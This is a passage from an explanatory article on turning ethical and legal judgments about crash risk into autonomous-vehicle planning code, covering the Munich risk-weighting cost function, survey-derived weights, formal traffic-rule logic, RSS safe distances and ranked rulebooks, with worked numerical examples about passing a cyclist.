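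From this they built a framework that keeps the experts' priority on safety but lets a car depart from the letter of the law if strict compliance would defeat more important values and the departure is justified. The framework is more permissive about crossing a double yellow line than German law, which does not let the car decide for itself to break a rule. A developer selling cars in Germany has to follow the statute, even if the experts have good reasons for an exception.

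The 13 categories from the interviews serve as a checklist, and a planner that ignores one may be incomplete. But the list is unweighted, so two developers could both follow it and build cars that pass the same cyclist at different distances. The sample is also narrow. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and referrals, and chose them for their expertise, not because they cycle on roads that driverless cars use.

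In a different kind of study, Michael Pflanzer, Veljko Dubljević and colleagues asked 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy to judge short written scenarios, or vignettes, about low-stakes choices by drivers. Typical choices of this kind are driving five miles an hour over the limit or rolling through a stop sign. NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* describes the study, which was published in June 2025.

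The researchers used the scenarios to test a model with three parts: the agent (the driver's character or intent), the deed (whether the driver followed the traffic rules) and the consequence (how things turned out). Participants found the conduct more acceptable when the agent, deed or consequence was better, and the effect of some parts depended on others. The researchers also measured whether participants leaned towards utilitarianism, rule-based ethics or virtue ethics, but found no sign that this changed how much each part counted.

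The agreement is interesting because philosophers of these schools disagree about so much else. Dubljević took it to mean that "we can generalize the findings". But agreement among philosophers does not show that other people judge the same way, and the team plans next to test broader populations in several languages. The model also needs work before a planner could use it. A car has no character to assess, so the developer must drop the agent from the model or replace it, perhaps with the purpose of the trip. The participants also knew how each story ended, whereas a planner has to choose before the outcome occurs.

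### Who should decide

Paulo and Kirchmair argue that the public should have the final say on dilemmas. Their book starts from the premise, as quoted by Hölzer, that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". Kirchmair's 2023 article gives the legal argument. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires states to protect life. Companies and private individuals have no right to make life-and-death decisions for others, except in emergencies such as a threat to their own lives. Once engineers can program the outcome of a crash, the state can no longer treat that outcome as fate, and it is making a decision even if it leaves the choice to a carmaker.

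Paulo and Kirchmair distrust raw survey results, for many of the reasons above, and do not propose to put the question to a vote. They also distrust moral theory that disregards what people think. Their method, which comes from the philosophers Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, gives a policy more support the better the policy matches the public's considered preferences and fits established moral theories. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker.

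For example, survey results conflict on whether the car should consider age. Moral Machine respondents preferred to spare the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants chose to treat young and old equally. Moral theories conflict too, since a utilitarian may count the years of life a young person stands to lose, while a Kantian rejects any distinction based on personal features. Human rights law forbids discrimination, including by age in most jurisdictions, which breaks the tie in favour of ignoring age.

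Under Paulo and Kirchmair's rules, regulators should reduce risk, put humans first, disregard personal characteristics, save the greatest number, respect traffic rules, and limit active interference and deliberate killing as far as possible. If five people are ahead of the car and one is beside it, saving the greatest number conflicts with limiting active interference, because the car would have to steer into the one to save the five. Paulo and Kirchmair call risk reduction the overarching principle, but it does not determine which of the other two rules takes priority.

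Hölzer welcomes Paulo and Kirchmair's claim that the public's intuitions should inform regulation, but objects that their book leaves out the engineer. The book presents its argument as a dialogue between two fictional professors, Principia and Skeptico. Hölzer adds a third character, Technico, who asks what a car can actually do. The book assumes that cars can drive everywhere and know the traffic along their whole route. Hölzer uses the term "ODD fallacy" for the assumption that a car that can drive itself in one operational design domain (ODD) will do equally well in others.

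The more important objection is that the trolley problem assumes changing course is a real option with a known result. A car that swerves may hit people it has not detected, and if it leaves the road it may lose grip or roll over. Hölzer concludes that braking must be the default in crash scenarios until cars can manage this uncertainty.

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, already comes close to this. It lets a car take evasive action only if three conditions hold. Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and must not force a vehicle in the target lane to brake harder than it can. The second condition rules out swerving into one person to save five. The regulation applies to systems that can still ask a human to take over, but Hölzer notes that such a request is useless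 moments before a crash.

The reply is convincing about current technology, and a tester can check a braking default much more easily than a rule about saving the greatest number. Yet making the car brake in its lane is also a moral choice, because if it cannot stop in time, the people in that lane bear the harm. Hölzer defends this choice partly by arguing that such dilemmas would mostly result from someone breaking the law, and that it seems wrong to endanger law-abiding bystanders to save the lawbreakers. That is a moral argument, and the public could reject it. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, but wrote the article as part of a doctorate at Hamburg University of Technology and gives only personal views in it.

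Neither side offers much guidance on the cyclist. A braking default takes effect when a collision is imminent, long after the planner has chosen its passing distance.

### One clause, and what it leaves to the programmer

The rule that a car must not weigh people by personal characteristics is about as widely accepted as any in this field. The German commission and Paulo and Kirchmair endorse it, and the act includes it. However, the German rules leave out details that a programmer needs to code it.

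| Feature | What the German rules provide | What someone must still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The memorandum names it as a personal characteristic | Whether frailty may raise the estimated harm |
| Helmet | They do not mention it | Whether a thing someone wears is a personal characteristic |
| Being in a car | The 2022 decree forbids ranking others below the occupants | Whether the protection of the car's body may lower the estimated harm |
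| Being one of several people | The act is silent and the commission was divided | Whether to count people, and how certain the count must be |
| Breaking a traffic rule | Section 1e is silent | Whether conduct is a personal characteristic |

A driverless car cannot ignore people's ages entirely. Germany's traffic code, in the text published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and those who need help, so as to rule out any danger to them. Section 1e requires the car to obey such rules. The planner therefore has to take age into account on the approach to a school, then disregard it once the car can no longer avoid endangering one life or another. Someone must define that moment, for instance as the point at which every candidate trajectory carries more than a set risk of death.

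Age can also affect the calculation without appearing in the formula. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car has two paths left, each with a 10% chance of hitting a different pedestrian. One pedestrian is 30 and would have a 20% chance of dying if hit. The other is 80 and would have a 40% chance. A planner that multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm gets a 2% risk of death on the first path and 4% on the second, so it steers towards the younger person.

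Whether condition (c) forbids this is debatable. If it does, the planner must use the same injury estimate for everyone and will sometimes accept a higher risk of death. If it does not, the planner will put more of the danger on some people because they are sturdier. The helmet raises the same problem more awkwardly, because a planner that counts its protection would steer towards the cyclist who was careful enough to wear one.

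A planner that used the same injury estimate for cyclists as for people inside cars would underestimate the harm to a cyclist in every comparison, because a cyclist has no vehicle body for protection. According to the German digital research institute bidt, existing laws and guidelines protect vulnerable road users and forbid decisions based on personal characteristics. These two rules are consistent only if being on a bicycle counts as a physical circumstance and not as a personal characteristic. Wearing a helmet could reasonably be classed as either, so the developer has to choose one and write down why.

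A planner that passes all these tests may still treat people unequally, because it depends on what the car's perception system detects. Hölzer notes that children's small size makes them harder for sensors to detect, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. To find and correct such gaps, engineers have to label people in the data by characteristics the planner must ignore, such as body size or skin tone, and compare detection rates.

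## Writing the judgment as a cost function

After deciding how to treat frailty, helmets and the protection of a vehicle body, a developer still has to express those decisions as numbers that a planner can compare. The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built in Munich is a good case to study because its formulas and code are public. Geisslinger's doctoral thesis on the same planner, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), corrects one of the formulas, proposes values for the weights and reports further tests.

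### From candidate trajectories to risks

The planner begins with a reference path, a line along the road towards the destination. It generates candidate trajectories by varying the car's final sideways distance from this line and its final speed. Each candidate covers the next two seconds, which at 50 km/h is about 28 metres of road. That is short for overtaking a cyclist, but Geisslinger found that longer horizons took more computing time without a significant improvement. A horizon of one second was too short to assess the risks of overtaking properly.

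For each candidate, the planner estimates the probability of a collision with every road user the car has detected. A neural network predicts each road user's future position as a probability distribution around the most likely path. The collision probability at a given moment is roughly the share of this distribution that the car's outline would cover. The distribution extends to places where nobody can drive, and Geisslinger points out that this makes the planner underestimate the probability of a collision. The calculation also leaves out errors such as a wrong estimate of where the cyclist is now.

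The planner then estimates harm, starting with how much a collision would change each party's speed:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

Here A and B are the two parties, m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a cyclist going the same way at 20 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h. A second formula converts this change into a harm value H between 0 and 1:

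H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ · Δv − c_area))

H is the estimated probability of an injury that doctors rate as serious or worse. The researchers fitted the coefficients to US crash data. The coefficient c_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Pedestrians and cyclists have their own coefficients, which give a higher H for the same change in speed.

These formulas settle some of the questions that German law leaves open. They leave out age and helmet use but include the protection a vehicle body gives. The planner has no data on how many people are in another vehicle, so it counts a full minibus as one road user. Geisslinger and colleagues also declined to rank death above a lifelong injury, so a collision likely to kill someone can get the same harm value as one likely to cause a serious, nonfatal injury.

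The planner multiplies probability by harm to get a risk for each moment of its two-second plan, and keeps only the highest value. Driving alongside a cyclist for the full two seconds therefore counts the same as coming equally close for an instant.

### A limit that applies before any weighing

The planner first sorts the candidates into four validity levels: those the car cannot physically drive, those that lead to a collision, those that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, and valid ones. It then chooses from the best level that contains any candidates. If at least one candidate is valid, the planner will not choose one that exceeds the risk limit, however much time it would save, so the limit works more like a ranked rule than a weight.

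Geisslinger illustrates this with a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a risk limit, the planner overtakes, because the cost of driving well below the target speed outweighs the added risk. With a limit of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, even though nobody wrote a rule about overtaking or safe distances.

The university's promise that the car always waits until the risk is acceptable depends on this limit. But if no valid candidate exists, the planner has to choose a candidate that exceeds the limit, and the promise no longer holds.

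Neither the preprint nor the thesis says what the limit should be. In simulation, Geisslinger tried values from one in a thousand to one in a million. The total harm from crashes fell from 15.21 without a limit to 12.00 at one in 100,000, then rose to 12.73 at one in a million. The strictest limit probably did worse than one in 100,000 because the simulated traffic never reacts, so a car that slows or stops can be hit by a vehicle that would have braked on a real road. The results therefore do not show which limit would be best in real traffic.

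### Four principles in one formula

The planner ranks the valid candidates by a cost that covers comfort, progress and risk. The risk part combines four principles, in line with the European expert group's call for shared ethical principles:

- Total risk (J_B) is the average of all road users' risks.
- Equality (J_E) is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users.
- Worst-off (J_M) is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ that scales it down.
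- Responsibility (J_R) is the sum of everyone's risks, each multiplied by a number r for that person's responsibility. This number is at least 0 and always less than 1.

Geisslinger uses small examples to show why no single principle is enough. A car using only the equality term would choose certain harm of the greatest possible severity to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option leaves both equally badly off. With only the worst-off term, it could accept injuries that are sure to happen in order to avoid an unlikely one that is somewhat worse.

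The planner adds the terms, each with its weight:

J_Risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

(The preprint prints the last term as J_B, which would cancel the first, but the text makes clear that J_R is meant.)

The minus sign makes the planner give less weight to the risk of someone who is responsible for the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues wrote that using the same weight w_B for both terms keeps the planner from ever trying to increase that person's risk for no benefit. Their formula does not guarantee this, because J_B is an average and J_R is a sum. With three road users, each person's risk is multiplied by one third in J_B and by r in J_R. If r is more than one third, the two terms together reward the planner for putting that person in more danger.

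The thesis corrects this by dividing J_R by the number of road users. A person with r = 0.5 then counts half as much as someone with no responsibility, and no one's weight falls below zero. Geisslinger explains that without such a safeguard the car could deliberately endanger the responsible person, which would amount to punishment. A tester who compared only the names of the principles with the ethics guidelines would have missed the error.

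### The cyclist, with numbers

Suppose the car can either pass wide of the cyclist, which brings it close to an oncoming car, or pass close to the cyclist. Both passes are valid and take the same time. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses invented risks and only the total-risk and equality terms. Bold marks the lower value in each of the last two columns.

| Pass | Risk to passenger | Risk to cyclist | Risk to oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference |
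|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 0.0020 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 | 0.0020 | **0.0013** |
| Close | 0.0002 | 0.0050 | 0.0002 | **0.0018** | 0.0032 |

The close pass has the lower total risk, but the wide pass spreads the risk more equally. If the total-risk weight is 1 and the equality weight is w, the cost function gives 0.0020 + 0.0013w for the wide pass and 0.0018 + 0.0032w for the close pass. The two are equal when w is about 0.11. Below that value, the car passes close and exposes the cyclist to five times the risk of the wide pass. Above it, the car passes wide and puts more of the risk on the passenger and the oncoming driver.

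The preprint gives both terms but no final weights, which it leaves to a social consensus among all road users. The ethical decision in this case is whether to set w above or below 0.11, so two developers could use the same published planner, with the same four principles, and treat the cyclist in opposite ways.

The maximum acceptable risk can override that decision. If no road user's risk may exceed 0.004, the close pass is invalid at any weight. A limit of one in 100,000, which performed best in the simulations, would rule out both passes and leave the car behind the cyclist.

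A high equality weight can also make the planner choose a path that leaves one person worse off and nobody better off, a problem philosophers call levelling down. Suppose a second wide pass doubles the cyclist's risk to 0.0020 and changes nothing for the other two people. The average risk rises by about 0.0003, but the average difference falls by about 0.0007, so the planner chooses the second pass over the first if w is more than 0.5. These two terms would produce levelling down with the equal weights that the preprint used in its simulations.

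The choice is just as sensitive to the risk estimates. If the software underestimated the cyclist's risk in the close pass by 10%, at 0.0045 instead of 0.0050, the threshold for w would rise from about 0.11 to 0.24. A car with w set to 0.2 would then pass close instead of wide, even though nobody had changed its weight.

Such errors are plausible. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tested their own planner with the Munich prediction network. They noticed that the network often gave physically impossible predictions and was overconfident, particularly about the first moments of a plan. When a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with one from a simpler model that assumes constant speed and turn rate.

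The example simplifies the planner's equality term, which in the thesis compares the risks of single collisions. The passenger would therefore have separate entries for the cyclist and the oncoming car. Geisslinger chose this because the car calculates the risk to itself from every nearby road user, but for each of them it includes only the risk of a collision with the car. Comparing totals would make the car seem to be in more danger than everyone else.

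### Who has set the weights so far

Geisslinger tried to obtain weights from the public with an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment. Its nine questions did not mention cars. Each offered two ways to distribute risk between two unnamed people, and participants answered as outside observers. This follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people judge fairness best when they do not know which position they will occupy.

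In one question, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of harm 0.6 and left the second unharmed. Option B gave the first person a 70% chance of harm 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of harm 1.0. The average risk is 0.24 in both options, so minimising total risk gives no reason to prefer either. Equality favours B because the two people's risks are closer together, and the worst-off principle favours A because the greatest possible harm is smaller. A participant who chose A therefore gave the worst-off principle more weight than equality. Each participant's weights were calculated as the best fit to all nine of their answers.

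Geisslinger had 247 participants after removing people who had clicked through too quickly. The average weights were 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. Some combination of the three principles matched all nine answers for 80.6% of participants; random answering would have produced a match for about 7%. This suggests that the principles describe how these people think about risk, at least in questions of this form.

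The averages are much weaker as a specification. About 80% of the participants were men, and most were Germans in their twenties. They also disagreed widely, especially about the worst-off principle. Geisslinger acknowledges that an average of such views is a compromise, not the consensus the planner needs. He suggests asking people in future which settings they could accept.

With these average weights, equality counts about 0.22 times as much as total risk, so the car in the example would pass wide. It would pass close if it used the weights of participants who gave equality less than about a tenth of the weight they gave total risk.

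The survey weights are also difficult to apply on the road. The survey questions involved harms with a probability of 10% or more, while a planner mostly compares very small risks. The survey also scored the worst-off principle by the harm itself, but the planner uses the power γ to scale that harm down to a range similar to that of the other terms. The effect of a 0.35 weight in traffic therefore depends on γ, which Geisslinger set by experiment and no participant considered.

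Nobody asked the participants about the trade-off between risk and delay, either, though it determines whether the car overtakes the cyclist at all, before any choice between passing wide and passing close. In the simulations, the weights for keeping to the target speed and to the lane came from experiments with a baseline planner.

The preprint also raises the possibility of countries, or even individuals, having their own weights, and calls user choice an important requirement. It leaves open how much the weights should be allowed to differ. A passenger who could lower the equality weight would be choosing how much danger a cyclist has to accept, and the cyclist would have no say.

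### What the simulations found

Geisslinger used the survey weights to repeat the preprint's comparison with a selfish planner and the standard planner, which ignores risk. The new comparison again covered 2,000 scenarios, and it added planners that follow a single principle. The table shows the total harm from the crashes that occurred. Because H estimates the probability of a serious injury, each figure is roughly the model's expected number of seriously injured road users.

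| Planner | Harm in the car | Harm outside the car | Of this, vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

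The planner with survey weights more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users compared with the selfish planner, from 3.41 to 1.50. Some of that harm shifted to people in other vehicles, whose harm rose from 3.16 to 4.23, calculated by subtracting the figure for vulnerable road users from the figure for everyone outside the car. That increase was about twice the rise in the car's own harm, which was 0.51, although the thesis describes the change as a shift of harm to the car.

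The planner with survey weights is also hard to tell apart from the one that minimises only total risk. Their results for vulnerable road users differ by 0.08, far less than one injury in 2,000 scenarios. Most of the benefit over the selfish planner seems to come from counting other people's risk at all, and the two fairness terms add little at these weights. Equality on its own protected vulnerable road users best, but it raised harm to people in the car by more than half compared with minimising total risk. The worst-off principle on its own did almost as badly as ignoring risk.

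Small differences in this table mean little because they come from few crashes. The scenarios also do not represent normal traffic, since many were designed to be critical. In a 2023 competition on the same platform, the winning planners solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other.

The simulated traffic could not react, so the simulations could not test the responsibility term either. If other road users can never give way, the car is always responsible for avoiding a collision. The preprint and the thesis therefore left this term out of their comparisons, and no result shows what effect the most contentious of the four principles has in practice.

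The prototype was too slow for a real car. By the thesis's timings on a laptop, predicting the movements of five road users and assessing 25 candidate trajectories would take about 0.17 seconds, while the car needs a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Faster code that assesses many candidates in parallel could probably close this gap. The ethical cost formula took about 0.1% of the computing time the new method added, and most of the rest went into estimating the risks.

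### The philosophers' objection

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) criticised the planner in the journal that had published it, *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo objected that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain scenarios.

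Rawls developed the worst-off principle for the basic institutions of a society, where it protects the people whom those institutions leave with least. The Munich term takes the principle out of that context, applying it to a single manoeuvre, and measures the greatest possible harm regardless of probability. The person facing that harm may be very unlikely to suffer it, so it is odd to call them the worst-off. Geisslinger acknowledges a related criticism in the literature, that the principle gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off.

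The thesis confirms that the principles conflict. Geisslinger compared where the car would be after two seconds if it followed only the total-risk, equality or worst-off principle. The positions were usually similar, but in some scenarios they were more than 15 metres apart on average.

The Munich team does not appear to have published a direct reply, but Geisslinger defends the planner in the thesis as a first suggestion, arguing that philosophers tend to look for ultimate, consistent solutions while engineers try to improve on what exists. On this view, the principles are combined because they conflict. This is a fair answer to the charge of inconsistency, since people also hold conflicting principles. But it does not justify any particular set of weights, and the decision depends more on the weights the more the principles conflict.

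### Risk from the other person's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues make a different criticism, that the Munich planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view, although the same manoeuvre can carry a different risk for each person involved. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in, its software may calculate that the gap is almost certainly safe, but the other driver does not know what the car will do next and may brake or swerve.

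The claim that the Munich planner ignores differences in both injury and uncertainty is half right. The planner does account for differences in injury, because its harm formula gives the cyclist and the car very different values. But it ignores differences in uncertainty, because it models how uncertain the car is about the cyclist and not how uncertain the cyclist is about the car.

One planner calculates two risk costs. The first is the danger to the car, based on the car's data about others on the road. The second is the danger to those others, based on what they are likely to know about the car. An egoistic version of the planner minimises the first cost, an altruistic version minimises the second, and a collective version minimises the average of the two.

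They tested the three versions in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at one type of T-junction, 71 merges and 65 from recordings of an American motorway. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk cost by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put the car at much more risk without consistently protecting others better than the collective version.

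The collective planner gave up little progress for this. At the T-junctions, the car covered about 52 metres on average with either the egoistic or the collective planner. The car also adapted to how well other drivers could predict it. In one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when they were fairly certain what it would do, but slowed down and took a larger gap further back when they were less certain.

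This adds a kind of context that the Munich cost function lacks, and it would matter for a cyclist who cannot see the car coming from behind. But the researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, at a low, moderate or high level for everyone in a scenario, because models that predict it are still at an early stage. The study therefore shows what a planner could do with this information, but not that a car can obtain it. The traffic did not react here either, so no driver braked or swerved in surprise. The percentages measure the planner's own risk costs, not injuries. Averaging the two costs equally is also a choice of weights, and Tolksdorf and colleagues did not ask anyone whether the car should value its passengers and other people in that proportion.

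### Context that never reaches the formula

Adjusting the weights cannot correct for a fact that the cost function leaves out. The responsibility term is the most vulnerable to this problem, because it depends on why people act as they do. To determine whether someone has broken a traffic rule, the Munich planner calculates the area that the person could reach both physically and legally. If a possible collision lies outside this area but where the person could still physically go, the planner treats the person as responsible and gives their risk less weight. The size of the reduction would depend on the type and severity of the violation, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave those values to future research.

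They also give a case that this method gets wrong. One pedestrian runs into the road carelessly, and another runs into it to escape an attacker. Both follow the same path at the same speed, so they get the same value of r. If that value is 0.5, the total-risk term counts only half the danger to the pedestrian being chased. The car's data may even include the attacker's position, but the formula has no term for being chased.

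The missing fact can be much more ordinary. Geisslinger describes a case where the car's software assigns responsibility for a risk to a vehicle that is only reacting to another vehicle outside the car's sensor range. Similarly, if a cyclist swerves across the line to avoid a door opening behind a parked van, the software could classify the swerve as reckless because the car's sensors cannot detect the door.

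A developer could add a term for each such case, but only after thinking of it and finding a way to detect it. It would be simpler to set r to zero for every pedestrian and cyclist, so that the planner never discounts their risk. That would protect the person being chased, but it would also give full weight to the risk to someone who runs in front of driverless cars for fun, knowing the cars will stop. Responsibility was included in the formula partly to discourage such people.

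## Writing the judgment as ranked rules

In a cost function, a large enough saving in time can outweigh almost any added risk unless a separate limit prevents it. Traffic law, by contrast, mostly sets out what drivers must do, and sometimes which duty comes first. Some developers therefore use ranked rules, which are written driving rules listed in order of priority. When two rules conflict, the higher one takes precedence. Developers have to turn rules written for people into formulas and then choose their order.

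### From a sentence of law to a formula

Several teams have formalised the German rule on following distance. Section 4 of the traffic code requires drivers, as a rule, to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, wrote it in a logic that has operators for time as well as for "and", "not" and "if":

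G( in_same_lane ∧ in_front_of ∧ ¬O[0,3]( cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) ) ⇒ keeps_safe_distance )

G means "at every moment", O[0,3] means "at some moment in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous time step". The inner bracket is therefore true only at the instant when another vehicle starts to cut in. The rule requires the car to be at a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane, unless that vehicle began cutting in within the last three seconds. Without the time operators, the car would break the rule whenever someone squeezed in front of it.

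Each named part of the rule is calculated from positions and speeds, so a computer can check the rule against a recorded drive or a candidate trajectory. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the same rule to check driving decisions proposed by a language model. Putting the rule in the model's prompt instead would have left its meaning open to interpretation.

The researchers chose the three seconds, which are not in the statute. They also chose a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead. With these values, the safe distance is about 5 metres at 54 km/h and 14 metres at 130 km/h. These distances are very short, but fewer than 65% of the vehicles in recordings from German motorways kept the safe distance.

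### One proof, several distances

Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, has a more cautious formula for the same duty. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, define the smallest safe gap between a rear car and a front car as:

d = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + ρ · a)² / (2 · b_r) − v_f² / (2 · b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate by up to a during that time, and must then brake by at least b_r. The front car brakes by at most b_f. (If the result is negative, the gap is zero.)

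Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 8 m/s² in front and 4 m/s² behind. The rear car covers 7.75 metres before it brakes, by which time it could be doing 16 m/s, and another 32 metres while braking. The front car needs about 14 metres to stop. The gap must therefore be about 26 metres. Different assumptions about braking give different gaps:

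| Hardest braking by the front car | Least braking by the rear car | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 26 m |
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 15 m |
| Stops instantly | 4 m/s² | 40 m |

The proof works for every row. It treats a situation as dangerous once the gap is smaller than the formula allows. A dangerous moment must come before any collision. At the first such moment the rear car still has just enough room, so it never hits the front car if it responds as the rule requires. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer-checked proof to confirm the result for cars driving one behind another, and derived monitors that detect when a simulated car departs from the model.

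The proof holds only if the front car never reverses or brakes harder than assumed, and the rear car brakes as hard as the formula requires. On a wet road where the rear car can't brake at 6 m/s², 15 metres is not enough. On a dry road it may be enough, but the rear car will sometimes brake hard, affecting both its passengers and whoever is following.

Choosing between 26 and 15 metres is therefore a value judgment about how much comfort and road space to give up for a margin of safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that treating every car ahead as able to stop instantly would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they argue that regulators should set the parameters. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) makes a similar point about RSS as a whole, describing its line between assertive and aggressive driving as one that depends on what a particular society accepts.

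### When two rules conflict

A yes-or-no formula gives little guidance when the car can't avoid breaking a rule. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) instead define a rule as a function that scores how badly each possible outcome breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. They used this method on the driverless cars of their company, nuTonomy. A speed-limit rule can count the seconds spent above the limit, so that a car that has to speed does so only briefly. A rule against hitting people can measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that slowing down reduces the violation even when the car can't avoid a collision.

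A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, there is a higher rule that it breaks less badly. When every rule has its own rank, the comparison starts with the highest rule, and a lower rule matters only if the outcomes tie on every rule above it.

The order can also leave some pairs of rules unranked or give several the same rank. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a weighted cost function corresponds to a rulebook whose rules all have equal rank. A developer can therefore combine the two methods, for instance by ranking the most important rules strictly and weighting the rest.

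Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the car's lane, next to a solid line. The developer wants the car to cross the line only if doing so endangers no oncoming vehicle, so the rule needs a definition of "endangers". For cars heading towards each other, the RSS formula adds the distances both need to respond and stop. It allows for gentler braking by the driver on the correct side.

In this invented example, the oncoming car is doing 15 m/s and the driverless car 5 m/s. Each may accelerate by 2 m/s² during a one-second response, after which the oncoming car brakes at 3 m/s² and the driverless car at 4 m/s². Together they need about 76 metres to stop. Passing the van takes four seconds, during which the two cars get 80 metres closer. The oncoming car must therefore be at least 156 metres away when the pass begins.

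The table ranks four rules from left to right. The nearest oncoming car is 155 metres away, one metre too close.

| Candidate trajectory | 1. Shortfall in gap to oncoming car (m) | 2. Path blocked | 3. Time over the line (s) | 4. Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 0 | Yes | 0 | 300 |
| Cross now | 1 | No | 4 | 0 |
| Let the oncoming car pass, then cross | 0 | No | 4 | 10 |

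The car lets the oncoming car pass and then crosses. This seems right, and the ranking makes the reason easy to follow. If the developer swapped rules 2 and 3, the car would wait for the van even on an empty road.

Censi and colleagues found a comparable effect when they planned a path past a stationary vehicle. With lane keeping ranked above clearance, the path stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle than the clearance rule allowed. When they swapped the two rules, the path crossed the lane boundary.

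### The price of a strict order

Now suppose that oncoming cars keep arriving, each one metre too close. Only the first two rows of the table remain, and the car waits. It would wait even if the delay were an hour, because nothing in the fourth column can make up for a one-metre shortfall in the first. Yet that metre matters only if the oncoming driver accelerates for a second and then brakes no harder than the formula assumes.

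If the developer assumed that the oncoming driver would brake at 4 m/s² instead of 3, the required gap would shrink to about 144 metres, and the car would go. So even with a strict order of rules, someone has to weigh safety against delay when they define a breach, and the list of priorities alone doesn't show how they did it.

Following a ranking strictly can do more harm when the ranking is questionable. In another test by Censi and colleagues, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to avoid a crash. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When the rulebook put avoiding blame first, by ranking collisions that would be the car's own fault above those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle coming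 the wrong way.

Developers can make a strict ranking less rigid by ignoring breaches below a threshold, though a tiny difference around that threshold can still decide the outcome. They can also rank two rules equally and add up breaches of them using weights, which raises the same questions as a cost function.

Uncertainty makes the difficulty worse, because a strict order that compared exact probabilities would accept any delay to make a collision even a billionth less likely. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend rulebooks to uncertain outcomes, but someone still has to decide how small a risk must be before it is treated as zero.

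The planner must also look far enough ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck on a road where a no-overtaking sign lies ahead. A planner with a short horizon doesn't detect the breach until it is too late to return to the right lane before the sign. A planner that looked only two seconds ahead could start a four-second pass of the van without detecting that it would break its highest-ranked rule.

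The number of rules in a rulebook is a poor guide to how much it covers. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software, and estimated that fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25, but the ones for turn signals and lane selection are placeholders that a car can never violate. Avoiding other vehicles is at priority level 9 and obeying traffic lights is at level 7. An auditor might well question why yielding to cross traffic is at level 1, next to limits on jerky acceleration.

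### Hard limits and costs

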